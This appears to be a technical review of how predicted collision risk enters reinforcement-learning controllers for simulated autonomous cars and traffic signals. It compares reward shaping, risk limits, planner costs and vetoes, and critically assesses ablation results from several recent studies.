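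The reward can also penalize both predicted risk and the collision itself. *How to Brake?* (2025) combines a penalty for the severity of actual collisions with a risk penalty based on time-to-collision. If the risk term were a calibrated probability, the effective penalty for a collision would be about $K + N\lambda$. With $K = 1{,}000$, $\lambda = 200$ and $N = 10$, this comes to 3,000, which is enough to make the car wait, whereas with the collision penalty alone it would go.

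### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer may want the prediction to speed up learning without making the car more cautious than the collision penalty already implies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every situation, and adds to the reward

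$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the situation before the step, $s'$ is the situation after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For collision risk, a natural choice is $\Phi(s) = -\lambda\,\hat p(s)$. The car then pays when the predicted risk rises and gets the payment back when it falls. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, moving from a risk of 0.0005 to 0.002 costs 1.5, and moving on to a situation with no risk returns 2.

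*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this cannot change the best policy. Over a run of $T$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting situation does not depend on the policy. In an endless run with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term for the final situation shrinks to zero. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their order stays the same. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a controller that moves in circles may still receive positive shaping rewards on some steps, but it cannot increase its total return by circling.

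Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other reward added to transitions may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. The plain risk penalty is not potential-based. In the left turn with a collision penalty of 1,000, a plain penalty of 200 at each of ten steps changes the best choice from going to waiting, while potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged.

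*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the potential must be zero in every final state, including a collision that ends the run. If the predicted risk just before impact is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 1,000, the final step adds 900 to the car's reward. This only cancels the penalties the car received as the risk rose, so it does not reward crashing. Setting the potential at a collision to −1,000 instead would increase the collision penalty by up to 1,000 and could change the best policy.

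The standard result covers potentials that depend only on the situation. If the potential also depends on the action, shaping shifts the learned value $Q'(s,a)$ of each action by a different amount. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the controller must then add the potential $\Phi(s,a)$ back and choose the action with the highest $Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$.

A poor potential can slow learning, even though it doesn't change the best policy. It may therefore change how a controller behaves if training stops early.

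### A limit on total risk

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c_t$ at each step and a limit $b$ on the expected total:

$$\max_\mu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le b$$

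If the cost is predicted risk, the designer chooses how much risk to tolerate instead of what a collision should cost. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, argue for this separation because combining safety and performance in one reward invites reward hacking. Like many others, they handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\mu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] - b\right)$$

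Training raises $\lambda$ when the total cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. This differs from a risk penalty in that training finds the weight, but for any fixed $\lambda$ the controller's problem is the same.

Suppose the limit for the left turn is 0.001 per turn, with the risk counted once. Always going at once would exceed the limit, while always waiting would use half of it. The best policy is to go at once in a third of cases and wait in the rest, because the average risk is then ⅓ × 0.002 + ⅔ × 0.0005 = 0.001. In theory, $\lambda$ settles at about 2,670, the break-even cost found earlier, because the two actions are equally good only at that value. The limit applies to the average, so the car takes twice the allowed risk in a third of its turns.

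The meaning of the limit depends on how the cost is defined. Hu and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to an actual collision and 1 to running a red light, so their cost requires no prediction. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) multiply a predicted collision probability by the estimated harm to each road user. They use the highest risk at any step of a planned path instead of the sum, so a danger that lasts for several steps counts only once per plan, though it can count again in later plans.

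Li and Okhrin's cost function combines the average risk, the inequality of risk between road users, and the worst possible harm regardless of its likelihood. A limit on this combined value does not translate into a number of collisions per thousand turns. The collision probability is also rough because it is zero unless the most likely paths overlap.

Limits on several risks can conflict. Lian and colleagues describe a cyclist cutting in ahead while another vehicle follows too closely. Braking lowers the risk of hitting the cyclist but raises the risk of being hit from behind, so the training updates for the two limits can partly cancel out. Their method gives more weight to the limit that is currently more urgent or has been harder to meet. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a multiplier, with separate networks that estimate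 risk and help move the chosen action into a safe region.

### A cost in a planner

A planner chooses by comparing candidate sequences of actions. It uses a world model, a learned simulator, to predict what would follow each sequence $\mathbf{a}$, and scores the result as

$$J(\mathbf{a}) = \hat G(\mathbf{a}) - W\,\bar p(\mathbf{a})$$

where $\hat G$ is the predicted return, $\bar p$ is the predicted collision risk and $W$ is its weight. The prediction acts at the moment of choice, so a designer can change $W$ without retraining the world model.

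Qu and colleagues' planner runs ten times a second. Each run has two rounds, and in each round the planner scores 135 action sequences of 16 steps, covering 1.6 seconds. It then carries out the first action of a weighted average of the best sequences. Its $\bar p$ is the average, over the 16 steps, of the predicted probability that a collision has happened by that step. A collision predicted with certainty at the first step gives 1, one at the ninth step gives 0.5, and one at the last step gives 1/16, so earlier collisions are penalized more heavily.

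Qu and colleagues set $W$ to 50, so that the penalty for a certain and immediate collision is about as large as the whole return of a good plan. The predicted return already includes a collision penalty, so the planner penalizes the same crash twice. They accept the double penalty because a rare event at one imagined step may have too little effect on the return.

The planner also has to combine predicted costs across possible futures. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst predicted cost up to a set time and the probability-weighted average after it. If a path has a cost of 0.1 in a future with 90% probability and 0.8 in one with 10%, the planner uses 0.8 before that time and 0.17 after it. It therefore requires only the car's first movements to be safe in every future the model considers.

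Abouelazm and colleagues also use collisions in a way that involves no risk prediction during driving. In training, they compare the learned cost $C_i$ of each candidate path with the cost $C^*$ of the path that an expert driver took:

$$\text{loss}_i = \max(0,\ C^* - C_i + m_i)$$

The margin $m_i$ grows with the distance from the expert's path and jumps if the candidate collides or leaves the road. If the expert's path has a cost of 0.1, a colliding path has a cost of 0.3, and the margin is 0.6, the loss is 0.4. Training then pushes the two costs apart until the colliding path's cost is at least 0.6 higher. The planner learns to rank colliding paths as worse, but its costs are not collision probabilities.

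### A veto on single actions

The fifth route compares the risk of a proposed action with a threshold $h$:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \hat p(s,a) \le h \\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A veto leaves the reward unchanged but removes actions whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, it blocks going now and allows waiting. Unlike a limit on average risk, the veto applies to every decision. It doesn't account for delay, so it would block the turn even if the next gap were ten minutes away.

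In the robot-arm experiments, the threshold determined how often a backup policy took over, and a threshold of 1 turned the veto off. For cars, the backup is usually emergency braking, according to Lian and colleagues. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses a less abrupt response. When its risk model predicts a collision within a set number of steps, the planner revises the proposed motion, taking into account the attempts it has already rejected. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) warns that fixed, conservative safety checks may intervene too often and slow traffic.

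A veto can also operate during training, as it did for the robot arm. The controller then learns which actions work with the veto in place, and it may propose dangerous actions because the veto prevents their consequences.

### When the prediction is wrong or missing

The routes fail differently, mainly because some use the risk model only in training and others depend on it at every step.

| Route | Predicted risk too low | Predicted risk too high | No prediction while driving |
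|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | May act as if the road were safe | May be too cautious | Unfamiliar input, and a zero may look like safety |
| Reward penalty | Learns to take the danger | Learns to wait too long | No effect |
| Limit on total risk | Exceeds the limit without detecting it | Becomes too cautious, or cannot meet the limit | No effect |
| Planner cost | Picks dangerous plans | Rejects good plans | Ignores this cost, unless designed to stop |
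| Veto | Allows dangerous actions | Uses the backup needlessly | Must allow everything or always use the backup |

With a limit on total risk, a model that is wrong by a constant factor can change the policy completely. Suppose the limit is still 0.001 per turn and the model returns half the true risk. Going now appears to meet the limit exactly, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the car always goes, at a true risk of 0.002. If the model instead returns three times the true risk, even waiting appears to carry a risk of 0.0015. No way of making the turn then appears to meet the limit, so $\lambda$ keeps growing until delay hardly matters, and the car never turns if standing still counts as free of risk.

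Qu and colleagues prove that a planner will, on average, overestimate the plan it selects, even when its errors average zero for every candidate. This happens because choosing the highest score favours plans that were scored too high. They also prove that the expected overestimate is at least as large as the expected loss from not choosing the truly best plan.

The routes also differ in whether a better risk model requires retraining the controller. A planner or a veto improves as soon as the new model is installed, although the threshold or weight may need adjusting. A policy trained with a risk penalty or limit keeps the effects of the old model's errors until it is retrained. A controller that receives the risk as an observation may also need retraining, because the same number could now mean something different.

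Combining a reward penalty with a veto does not help much if both use the same risk model, because when the model underestimates an action's risk enough to make the penalty too small, the veto also fails to block the action.

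## Does a risk signal make simulated vehicles crash less?

In most simulated experiments, vehicles with a risk signal crashed less often than similar vehicles without one. The reported reductions range from about a tenth, which is too small to distinguish from chance, to more than four fifths. There is less evidence that learned collision forecasts caused these reductions. Some of the largest reductions came from hand-written formulas, and a controller without a separate collision forecast did about as well as the most elaborate system that had one.

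The most direct evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how the results change. Comparisons between two complete systems are harder to interpret because the systems usually also differ in their training data, networks and available actions.

In 2020, Kamran and colleagues designed a reward function that penalized risky situations at junctions with a blocked view. In 2023, Candela and colleagues at Imperial College London combined a collision-prediction model with reinforcement learning. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 include a version of the controller without the risk signal. These experiments all took place in simulation, so their collision rates are not estimates of collision rates on real roads.

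### A learned risk model at a junction without signals

Dong and Guo tested their controller in the traffic simulator SUMO, at a four-way junction with traffic volumes from Colorado Springs. The controller learns through soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards some randomness so that the controller keeps trying alternatives.

The risk model is a Transformer, a neural network that computes a weight, called attention, for each part of a sequence, here the ten most recent pairs of situation and action. In a standard Transformer, the weights depend only on scores that the network learns. Dong and Guo add a fixed bias towards recent steps:

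$$\text{weight}_j \propto \exp\big(\text{score}_j + 0.2\,(j-9)\big), \qquad j = 0, \ldots, 9$$

Step 9 is the latest. If all the learned scores were equal, the oldest step would get about 17% of the weight of the latest one. Three more layers turn the result into the predicted risk.

The risk model and the controller train together over 500 simulated episodes. At each step, the car acts, the current risk model rates the last ten pairs, and the program stores a reward that includes this rating. After each episode, the controller learns from a sample of stored steps and the risk model learns from a sample of labelled runs. The published procedure does not recalculate old rewards, so the controller also learns from ratings by earlier versions of the risk model, which had trained on fewer collisions.

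In the main test, a first-come-first-served rule caused no collisions, but cars waited 199 seconds on average. An earlier learned method by Wang and colleagues had a collision rate of 0.19% of the cars that got through and an average wait of 62 seconds, compared with 0.1% and 51 seconds for Dong and Guo's controller. Reliably telling 0.19% from 0.1% takes about 28,000 cars per method, and the 1,500 test rounds could plausibly have included that many. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of the risk signal, because the earlier method could only choose between "go" and "stop" and relied on a separate rule to settle conflicts.

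The ablation removes that problem, but its differences are tiny. The collision rate was 0.068% without a risk model, 0.076% with a standard Transformer, and 0.061% with the full model. The standard Transformer's prediction barely changed when Dong and Guo replaced full acceleration with full braking. A car can't learn which action is safer from a signal that stays the same whatever it does, so it makes sense that this version did no better than the one without a risk model. However, reliably telling 0.068% from 0.061% would take about two million cars per version. Each figure is an average over three tests of 1,000 simulation steps at a single junction, and far fewer cars than that could have passed through in that time.

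The reward also gives the risk signal little influence. A separate safety term, with a weight of 10, rewards acceleration when there is no conflict and braking when there is one. This term changes by 20 points between full acceleration and full braking. In the situation used to test the full model's sensitivity, the same switch lowered the predicted risk from 0.99 to 0.29, which changes the reward by only 3 × 0.70 = 2.1 points.

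The experiment may also not have tested a risk penalty, because the published formula has the wrong sign for one. The traffic results do not settle this. In the ablation, the values in the column labelled "queue length" were a third lower with the full model, which could mean that cars entered at better moments or that they drove more boldly. The released code should show which sign the experiments used.

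In the training labels, near-stops inside the junction also count as collisions. By that definition, the collision rate settled at about 3% during training. In the tests, where only real collisions counted, the rate was 0.1% or less, so most of the events that the risk model learned to predict late in training were probably near-stops.

### A planner with and without a collision forecast

Qu and colleagues ran a cleaner ablation on SAFER, a system that plans with a world model. They compared two planners that use the same trained network and differ only in whether they subtract predicted collision risk from a plan's score.

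SAFER first learns from about 22 million steps of driving in the CARLA simulator, or roughly 610 hours. An expert program drove some of these steps, thirteen partly trained programs drove others, often badly, and in the rest the expert made scripted mistakes such as braking late. The recordings contain 30,566 collisions and, for every step, the action the expert would have taken. When the expert would have braked for a hazard, a collision within 1.6 seconds was about half as common if the car braked as if it didn't. The data therefore show how similar dangers turn out under different actions, which recordings of careful driving rarely do.

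The world model receives the last 16 steps of driving and a candidate sequence of 16 actions. It predicts all 16 future situations in one pass, which is faster than predicting them one after another. Separate parts of the network then estimate the rewards, the chance that the drive continues, the value of the final situation, and the probability that a collision has happened by each step. Qu and colleagues call the part that estimates collision probability the risk head.

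The risk head learns only from collisions and traffic violations recorded by the simulator, with an added constraint on how braking may change its output. Training gives each positive example 20 times the normal weight, which multiplies the predicted odds by 20. This alone would turn a true risk of 5% into a prediction of about 51%. The planner's weight of 50 is therefore not a penalty per unit of true collision probability.

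In the tests, each controller drove 76 routes of 0.5 to 4.9 kilometres three times in dense simulated traffic. It received a map of its surroundings directly from the simulator, so it never had to recognise a pedestrian in camera images.

| Controller | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert, no planning | 19.5 | 27.9 | 85.1% |
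| Planner without risk penalty | 20.6 | 31.7 | 91.7% |
| Planner with risk penalty | 12.7 | 28.3 | 94.7% |
| Final SAFER system | 5.5 | 16.0 | 89.0% |
| IQL | 4.2 | 19.3 | 75.4% |
| DreamerV3 | 1.1 | 17.1 | 88.2% |

The risk penalty reduced pedestrian collisions by 38% and raised the share of routes completed without any collision from 38% to 50%. The driving score, which multiplies the completed share of a route by penalties for infractions, rose from 0.62 to 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.13 for the gain. Vehicle collisions fell by only 11%, less than the variation between repeated tests, and remained about as common as with plain imitation. Planning without the penalty had slightly increased them, so the penalty may mainly have offset that increase.

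Two decisions show how the penalty works. In one, the car approached a pedestrian at the inside of a left bend. The imitated manoeuvre cut the corner towards the pedestrian, while the planner's choice stayed in the lane and scored 19.8 points higher. The risk penalty accounted for 8.8 of those points, and the other 10.9 came from the predicted return, because the world model already predicted low rewards near the kerb. In the other, another car was about to cut in, and the penalty accounted for 7.6 points of a 10-point lead. The risk head can therefore matter a great deal when the ordinary reward differs little between the options, but some of its information is already in the rest of the score.

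Unlike the planner in the ablation, the final system had 6.5 million extra steps of training, including scenes in which pedestrians step into the car's path. Qu and colleagues also let it continue learning from its own driving. Together, these changes removed another 7.2 pedestrian collisions per 100 kilometres, about as many as the 7.9 removed by the risk penalty.

### The rival without a risk head

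DreamerV3, a general-purpose reinforcement learner that trains inside its own world model, is the most important comparison for judging whether a separate risk forecast helps. Qu and colleagues trained it on the same recordings as the final SAFER system, including the extra pedestrian scenes, but without the expert's labels or a risk head. DreamerV3 hit pedestrians a fifth as often as SAFER. Its driving score was 0.82 against SAFER's 0.80, but the difference was not statistically significant. IQL, a method that learns from recordings without a world model, also hit slightly fewer pedestrians than SAFER, although it completed fewer routes.

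This result means that a separate risk forecast is unnecessary for a low pedestrian collision rate in these simulations. DreamerV3's reward penalised collisions, and a learner trained on many crashes can apparently get enough information from an ordinary penalty of that kind. The result doesn't show that the risk head made SAFER worse, because the systems differ in many other ways.

The order changed in MetaDrive, a simulator that rebuilt 100 test scenes from recorded traffic. SAFER and DreamerV3 crashed about equally often in ordinary scenes, at 18.6% and 19.4%. When another car was programmed to cross the tested car's path, SAFER crashed in 31.4% of scenes and DreamerV3 in 44.3%. But SAFER had trained in MetaDrive for a million steps after its initial training and DreamerV3 had not, so the risk head may not explain the gap. CurricuVLM, which trains on generated dangerous scenes, had the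 lowest crash rate when another car crossed the path, at 25.1%.

SAFER's remaining crashes in CARLA also show the limits of its forecast. Qu and colleagues examined 68 collisions in which the car was moving. Two seconds before impact, the risk head separated these drives from safe ones well (AUROC 0.89), but the median predicted collision probability stayed below 2% right up to impact. Only about one in twenty of the collisions with vehicles or pedestrians ever received a prediction above 50%. At 2%, the risk penalty is at most one point, compared with a return of around 50 for a good plan.

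The same kind of forecast had seemed much more accurate on crashes caused by other drivers in the training recordings, where the median prediction was close to 100% once the impact was within 1.6 seconds. Part of the difference is a selection effect, because the planner avoids the collisions it predicts and the remaining crashes are those it missed. The high accuracy on recorded crashes is therefore weak evidence of how many more crashes a larger risk penalty could prevent.

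### Hand-written risk measures

A risk signal can come from a hand-written formula instead of a learned model. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) added one to the reward for a car crossing junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The car used a camera and a laser scanner, and its controller chose a target speed and a position within the lane.

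For vehicles in the same or opposite direction and for fixed obstacles, the penalty depends on the gap along the road and the gap across it. If $g_x$ and $g_y$ are these gaps, each divided by the clearance desired in that direction, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{\left(1 + g_x^{\,m} + g_y^{\,n}\right)^4}$$

The exponents $m$ and $n$ set how much each direction matters. The penalty is 1 at contact and, for a car directly ahead, falls to 1/16 when the gap equals the desired clearance.

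One version of the penalty uses fixed clearances, and another uses clearances that grow with speed. The second assumes a bad case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as possible while the controlled car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. If both cars travel at 4 metres per second, the desired clearance is about 4.7 metres. For crossing vehicles, the formula uses time-to-collision, and the penalty rises from zero at seven seconds to its maximum at 0.7 seconds. The penalty is based only on the most dangerous nearby vehicle or obstacle.

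Abouelazm and colleagues trained one controller with this term in its reward and one without it. The rewards were otherwise identical, and both penalised collisions. They tested both controllers at three junctions not used in training.

| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with risk term | Left the road without risk term | Left the road with risk term |
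|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

With the risk term, collisions fell by 38% to 45%. The study's headline figure of 21% matches the average drop in percentage points. However, the controller with the risk term left the road far more often, apparently to keep its distance from other vehicles, and these departures offset 38% to 54% of the reduction in collisions. The share of successful crossings still rose by 9 to 15 percentage points, so the risk term helped overall. The study does not report how much these results vary between training runs, which matters because reinforcement learning can produce quite different controllers from the same reward.

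*Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025) tests whether prediction improves such formulas. Its signal, Safety Potential, is a time-weighted forecast of how much the paths of the controlled car and other vehicles will overlap over a short horizon. The study used this signal in the reward for a car on a simulated roundabout and compared it with three alternatives.

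| Safety signal in the reward | Collisions | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.75% | 78% |
| Distance to other vehicles | 12.5% | 81% |
| Time-to-collision | 10.25% | 88.25% |
| Safety Potential | 3% | 94% |

Both simpler measures roughly halved the collision rate, and the forecast reduced it much further. This is the best evidence among these experiments that the content of a risk signal matters, because the three controllers with a safety signal still had widely different results. A roundabout suits a path-based forecast particularly well, because vehicles follow curved paths and time-to-collision assumes that each keeps its current course. The advantage could be smaller on straight roads. Adding a simple reactive guard during driving brought collisions below 1% without reducing the success rate.

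### Risk as a limit

The remaining two experiments use risk mainly as a quantity the controller must keep below a limit. Their results suggest that the training method can matter as much as the risk signal.

Lian and colleagues tested BAP-SRL, their method for handling several risk limits at once, at one simulated junction with three hazards. A cyclist runs a red light and may rush across, yield, or slow down and then accelerate. Another vehicle follows one metre behind the controlled car, and a third drives beside it and may change lane. The risk from each is an approximate collision probability multiplied by the expected change in the controlled car's speed on impact. The probability is a simple function of time-to-collision:

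$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)^2 \quad \text{for TTC between 0 and 1.5 seconds, and 0 above that}$$

At 0.75 seconds this gives 25%, whatever share of such encounters really ends in a crash.

BAP-SRL had a collision rate of 9%, compared with 44% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method without limits, and 23% for the usual version of PPO with limits. These figures do not show the effect of adding a risk signal, because the study defines a single reward that includes a risk penalty, so PPO apparently received one too. GradS, a different way of combining the limits, had a collision rate of 46%, although it was designed for the same kind of problem. A risk signal evidently does not guarantee safe driving if training handles it badly.

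None of the study's ablations removes the risk signal. One stops the method from using current risk to decide which limits get more weight during training, and the collision rate rises from 9% to 18%. Another gives the cyclist the same basic priority as the two vehicles, which also raises the overall collision rate to 18% and the rate of collisions with the cyclist from 2% to 9%. With the stated 100 test runs, the difference between 9% and 18% is at the edge of what chance could explain.

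BAP-SRL avoided the cyclist much more often than PPO did, but the vehicle behind hit the BAP-SRL vehicle in 3% of runs, compared with none for PPO. BAP-SRL also gave the least smooth ride of the methods tested. Both results are consistent with harder braking for the cyclist while another vehicle is close behind.

Li and Okhrin trained their ethics-aware controller in MetaDrive on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, and tested it on 75 others. They mainly report modelled risks rather than collision rates. The average risk to other road users was 0.398 for a controller trained without the ethical cost, 0.158 when they subtracted the cost from the reward, and 0.071 for their full method with its strictest limit. The risk to the car itself fell from 0.082 to 0.029.

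These reductions partly reflect how Li and Okhrin measured risk. The training cost and the test results use the same formula for collision probability and harm, so a controller that exploited an error in the formula would also do well in the test. For pedestrians and cyclists, the formula used their actual future positions with some noise added, which a car on the road could not know. Time-to-collision is a partly separate check. With the full method, only three isolated cases had both a time-to-collision below two seconds and a high modelled risk to others, far fewer than without the ethical cost.

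The experiment also included an unprotected left turn. The controller trained without the ethical cost let an opposing car turn first, but approached so fast that the time-to-collision fell to 0.4 seconds. There was no crash, so this would have counted as a success if collisions were the only measure. The full method kept the modelled risk lower throughout the turn.

The ablations suggest that the controller also needs enough practice with dangerous moments. In the full method, tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.6 steadily lowered the risk to others from 0.099 to 0.071. This did not happen when Li and Okhrin removed either the network's memory of earlier steps or the more frequent replay of surprising and high-cost moments. The recorded cost was close to zero most of the time, so without extra replay the learner rarely saw examples from which it could learn to reduce risk.

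### Better information or a heavier penalty

Adding predicted risk to a reward that already penalises collisions gives the controller earlier and more specific feedback, but it also increases the total penalty for a collision. Either change could reduce crashes. Separating their effects would require a comparison controller with no risk signal but a heavier collision penalty, tuned so that both controllers cause the same delay. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

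A heavier penalty alone would usually make a car slower or more hesitant, so the results on speed and progress help show whether the risk signal does more than that. In the experiment by Abouelazm and colleagues, the average speed with the risk term was 6% higher in light traffic and 4% lower in the densest traffic, and the car almost never ran out of time. SAFER's planner got stuck on 4.8% of drives with the risk penalty and 7.0% without it. These cars did not avoid collisions simply by standing still, which suggests that the signal helped them choose better moments to move or better paths.

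The large reductions all come from controllers that initially crashed very often. Even the final SAFER system hit a vehicle or pedestrian about once every 4.7 kilometres. In Dong and Guo's ablation, where fewer than one car in 1,000 collided, the risk signal's effect, if any, was too small to measure. A signal that corrects frequent, obvious mistakes may help much less when the remaining crashes are rare and hard to foresee, as SAFER's missed collisions suggest.

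It is also unclear whether a learned collision probability works better than a simple geometric formula. The roundabout study compares a path forecast with time-to-collision, but none of these experiments tests a learned probability and a geometric formula in the same controller and compares the crashes.

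## What changes when the controller runs traffic signals or a whole network?

A signal controller affects the risk of everyone who uses a junction, but only indirectly, by deciding who gets a green light and for how long. In simulation, signals rewarded for low predicted risk have lowered their risk measures by 1% to 87%. The largest reductions come from models of queues and traffic flow, so a controller can earn much of the reward by keeping traffic moving. Experiments on whole networks count simulated collisions, but most penalise collisions after they happen rather than predicting them.

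*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Optimization in Work Zone* (2026) notes that most learned signal controllers optimise traffic flow and that researchers check safety only afterwards.

### One decision, many road users

A signal controller can extend a green light, switch to another phase (a set of movements that have green together) or choose the length of the next phase. Each choice slightly changes the collision risk for dozens of road users, whereas a car's controller can brake for one particular cyclist.

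Suppose that in each signal cycle, a green arrow lowers the collision risk of six left-turning drivers by ten in a million each, but the longer red light it requires raises the rear-end collision risk of 80 other drivers by one in a million each. Over a million cycles, the arrow prevents 60 collisions and causes 80. A controller that only counts collisions should drop the arrow, but one that also weighs injuries might keep it, because turning collisions are often severe.

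The effects are also delayed. Some of the 80 drivers reach the back of the queue a minute after the decision, and others leave in a dense group that meets a red light at the next junction. The controller may not observe that junction, so its reward can improve while the risk moves there.

### Predicted conflicts and crashes in the reward

Traffic engineers call near misses conflicts. Essa (2021), in *Real-time Safety and Mobility Optimization of Traffic Signals in a Connected-vehicle Environment*, presented a signal controller that he and Tarek Sayed developed at the University of British Columbia. Its reward comes from models that predict rear-end conflicts in each lane during each signal cycle. The most detailed model is

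$$\hat Y = V^{1.239}\,\exp(-1.624 + 0.294A - 0.828P + 0.119S)$$

Here $V$ is the traffic volume. A red light causes a wave of stopping cars that spreads backwards, and $A$ is the wave's extent in space and time, while $S$ is its speed. $P$, the platoon ratio, rises when more cars arrive during green. Doubling the volume multiplies the predicted conflicts by about 2.4, while raising $P$ by 0.5 cuts them by a third. The controller either extends the current green or switches, and its reward is minus the sum of $\hat Y$ over all lanes.

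Essa compared this controller with an actuated one, which adjusts green times when it detects vehicles, at two simulated junctions in British Columbia. Conflicts fell by 49% and 37%, total delay by 12% and 23%, and stops by 47% and 27%. Conflicts and delay fell together because rear-end conflicts mostly arise when cars join a queue, so shorter queues reduce both. We can conclude little from this result about left turns across traffic, where protecting drivers usually adds delay.

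As in Li and Okhrin's experiment, the test results appear to come from the same models that set the reward. The models are fairly accurate for this purpose. Essa compared their predictions from simulated traffic with conflicts in 54 hours of video and found an average error of 29% before calibration and 19% after. A standard tool that counts conflicts directly in simulated vehicle paths had errors of 87% before calibration and 55% after.

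A related controller replaces conflicts with a crash prediction based on extreme value theory, which extrapolates from near misses to collisions. *Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2023) summarises tests at two simulated junctions modelled on Surrey, British Columbia. The researchers tried two rewards. One was the predicted crash risk of each signal cycle, which is zero in safe cycles. The other was a graded score that also distinguishes very safe cycles from barely safe ones.

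| Reward | Risky cycles, first junction | Risky cycles, second junction | Average change in travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (actuated signals) | 103 | 139 | – |
| Predicted crash risk | 18 | 22 | −16% |
| Graded safety score | 13 | 29 | −7% |

The graded score should be easier to learn from, because it changes even when no crash is imminent. But it did better at only one of the junctions and saved less travel time. Both rewards depend on data from connected vehicles, which broadcast their position and speed. Crash risk fell by 43% to 45% when half of the vehicles were connected, but there may be no significant benefit when fewer than about 20% are.

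Reyad (2025) extended this approach to a corridor of three junctions in *Advancing intersection safety with adaptive traffic signal control in evolving connected autonomous vehicle networks*. The study tested both a central controller and separate learners, and reports that safety improved substantially and traffic did not slow.

### Weighing safety against delay

Gong and colleagues (2020) used a different crash model, trained on real crash records, and kept safety and delay apart for longer. Their controller learns a separate value for each goal and chooses the signal with the highest weighted sum:

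$$Q(s,a) = w_1 Q_{\text{delay}}(s,a) + w_2 Q_{\text{safety}}(s,a)$$

A designer can then see how much each goal contributed to a decision. However, if each value assumes that all later decisions will serve its own goal, their sum assumes an outcome that no single controller can achieve. The crash model also needs detailed local records, which are unavailable for most roads.

Mirbakhsh and Azizi (2024), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal's Safety and Efficiency Improvement by Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that Gong's controller greatly lowered crash risk but was slightly slower than one that optimised only traffic flow. Their own controller uses conflicts instead of crash records, counting one whenever a car's time-to-collision with the car ahead falls below three seconds. At a simulated junction in Changsha, China, they report over 16% fewer conflicts, with waiting time only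 0.64% longer than with a learner that ignored safety. Left turns there already had their own phase, so this result again concerns rear-end conflicts.

### Putting a price on predicted crashes

Weights such as $w_1$ and $w_2$ are hard to justify, because nobody knows how many seconds of delay one conflict is worth. Chan, Nassir and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model (RECOSAM)*, expressed both in money. They simulated a junction in Melbourne, where cars drive on the left and the risky turn is to the right, and assigned each conflict a crash probability based on its time-to-collision (TTC) in seconds:

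$$P(\text{crash}) = e^{-\text{TTC}/0.5}$$

This gives a crash probability of 5% at 1.5 seconds and 37% at half a second. Chan and colleagues based the 0.5 on an assumed driver reaction time, so the probabilities are not calibrated to crash records. They multiply the crash probability by the chance of a fatal or serious injury and by an official value for avoiding a crash of that severity. For example, a conflict with a TTC of one second and a 50% chance of serious injury costs 0.135 × 0.5 × 85,296, or about 5,800 Australian dollars.

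Calculating these costs takes 60 simulations per traffic situation, which is too slow for a traffic signal in operation, so a set of decision-tree models learned to predict the cost from the traffic volume, the shares of vehicles turning and the planned signal phases. The controller can use these predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one, but the models explain only 52% to 69% of the variation in cost.

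Chan and colleagues then trained one controller to reduce delay and another to reduce both delay and predicted safety cost. Per simulated hour, the second controller's safety cost was about 19 dollars (1.4%) lower than the first's, but its delay cost was 58 dollars (6%) higher, so its total cost was 1.6% higher.

Chan and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of pursuing two goals and to the small set of ten signal timings. But both controllers apparently chose from the same ten. If the reward was the unweighted sum of the two penalties, the second controller could have done better by choosing the same timings as the first. The result therefore suggests a problem with training or with the predictions, and it doesn't show what trade-off safety requires at this junction.

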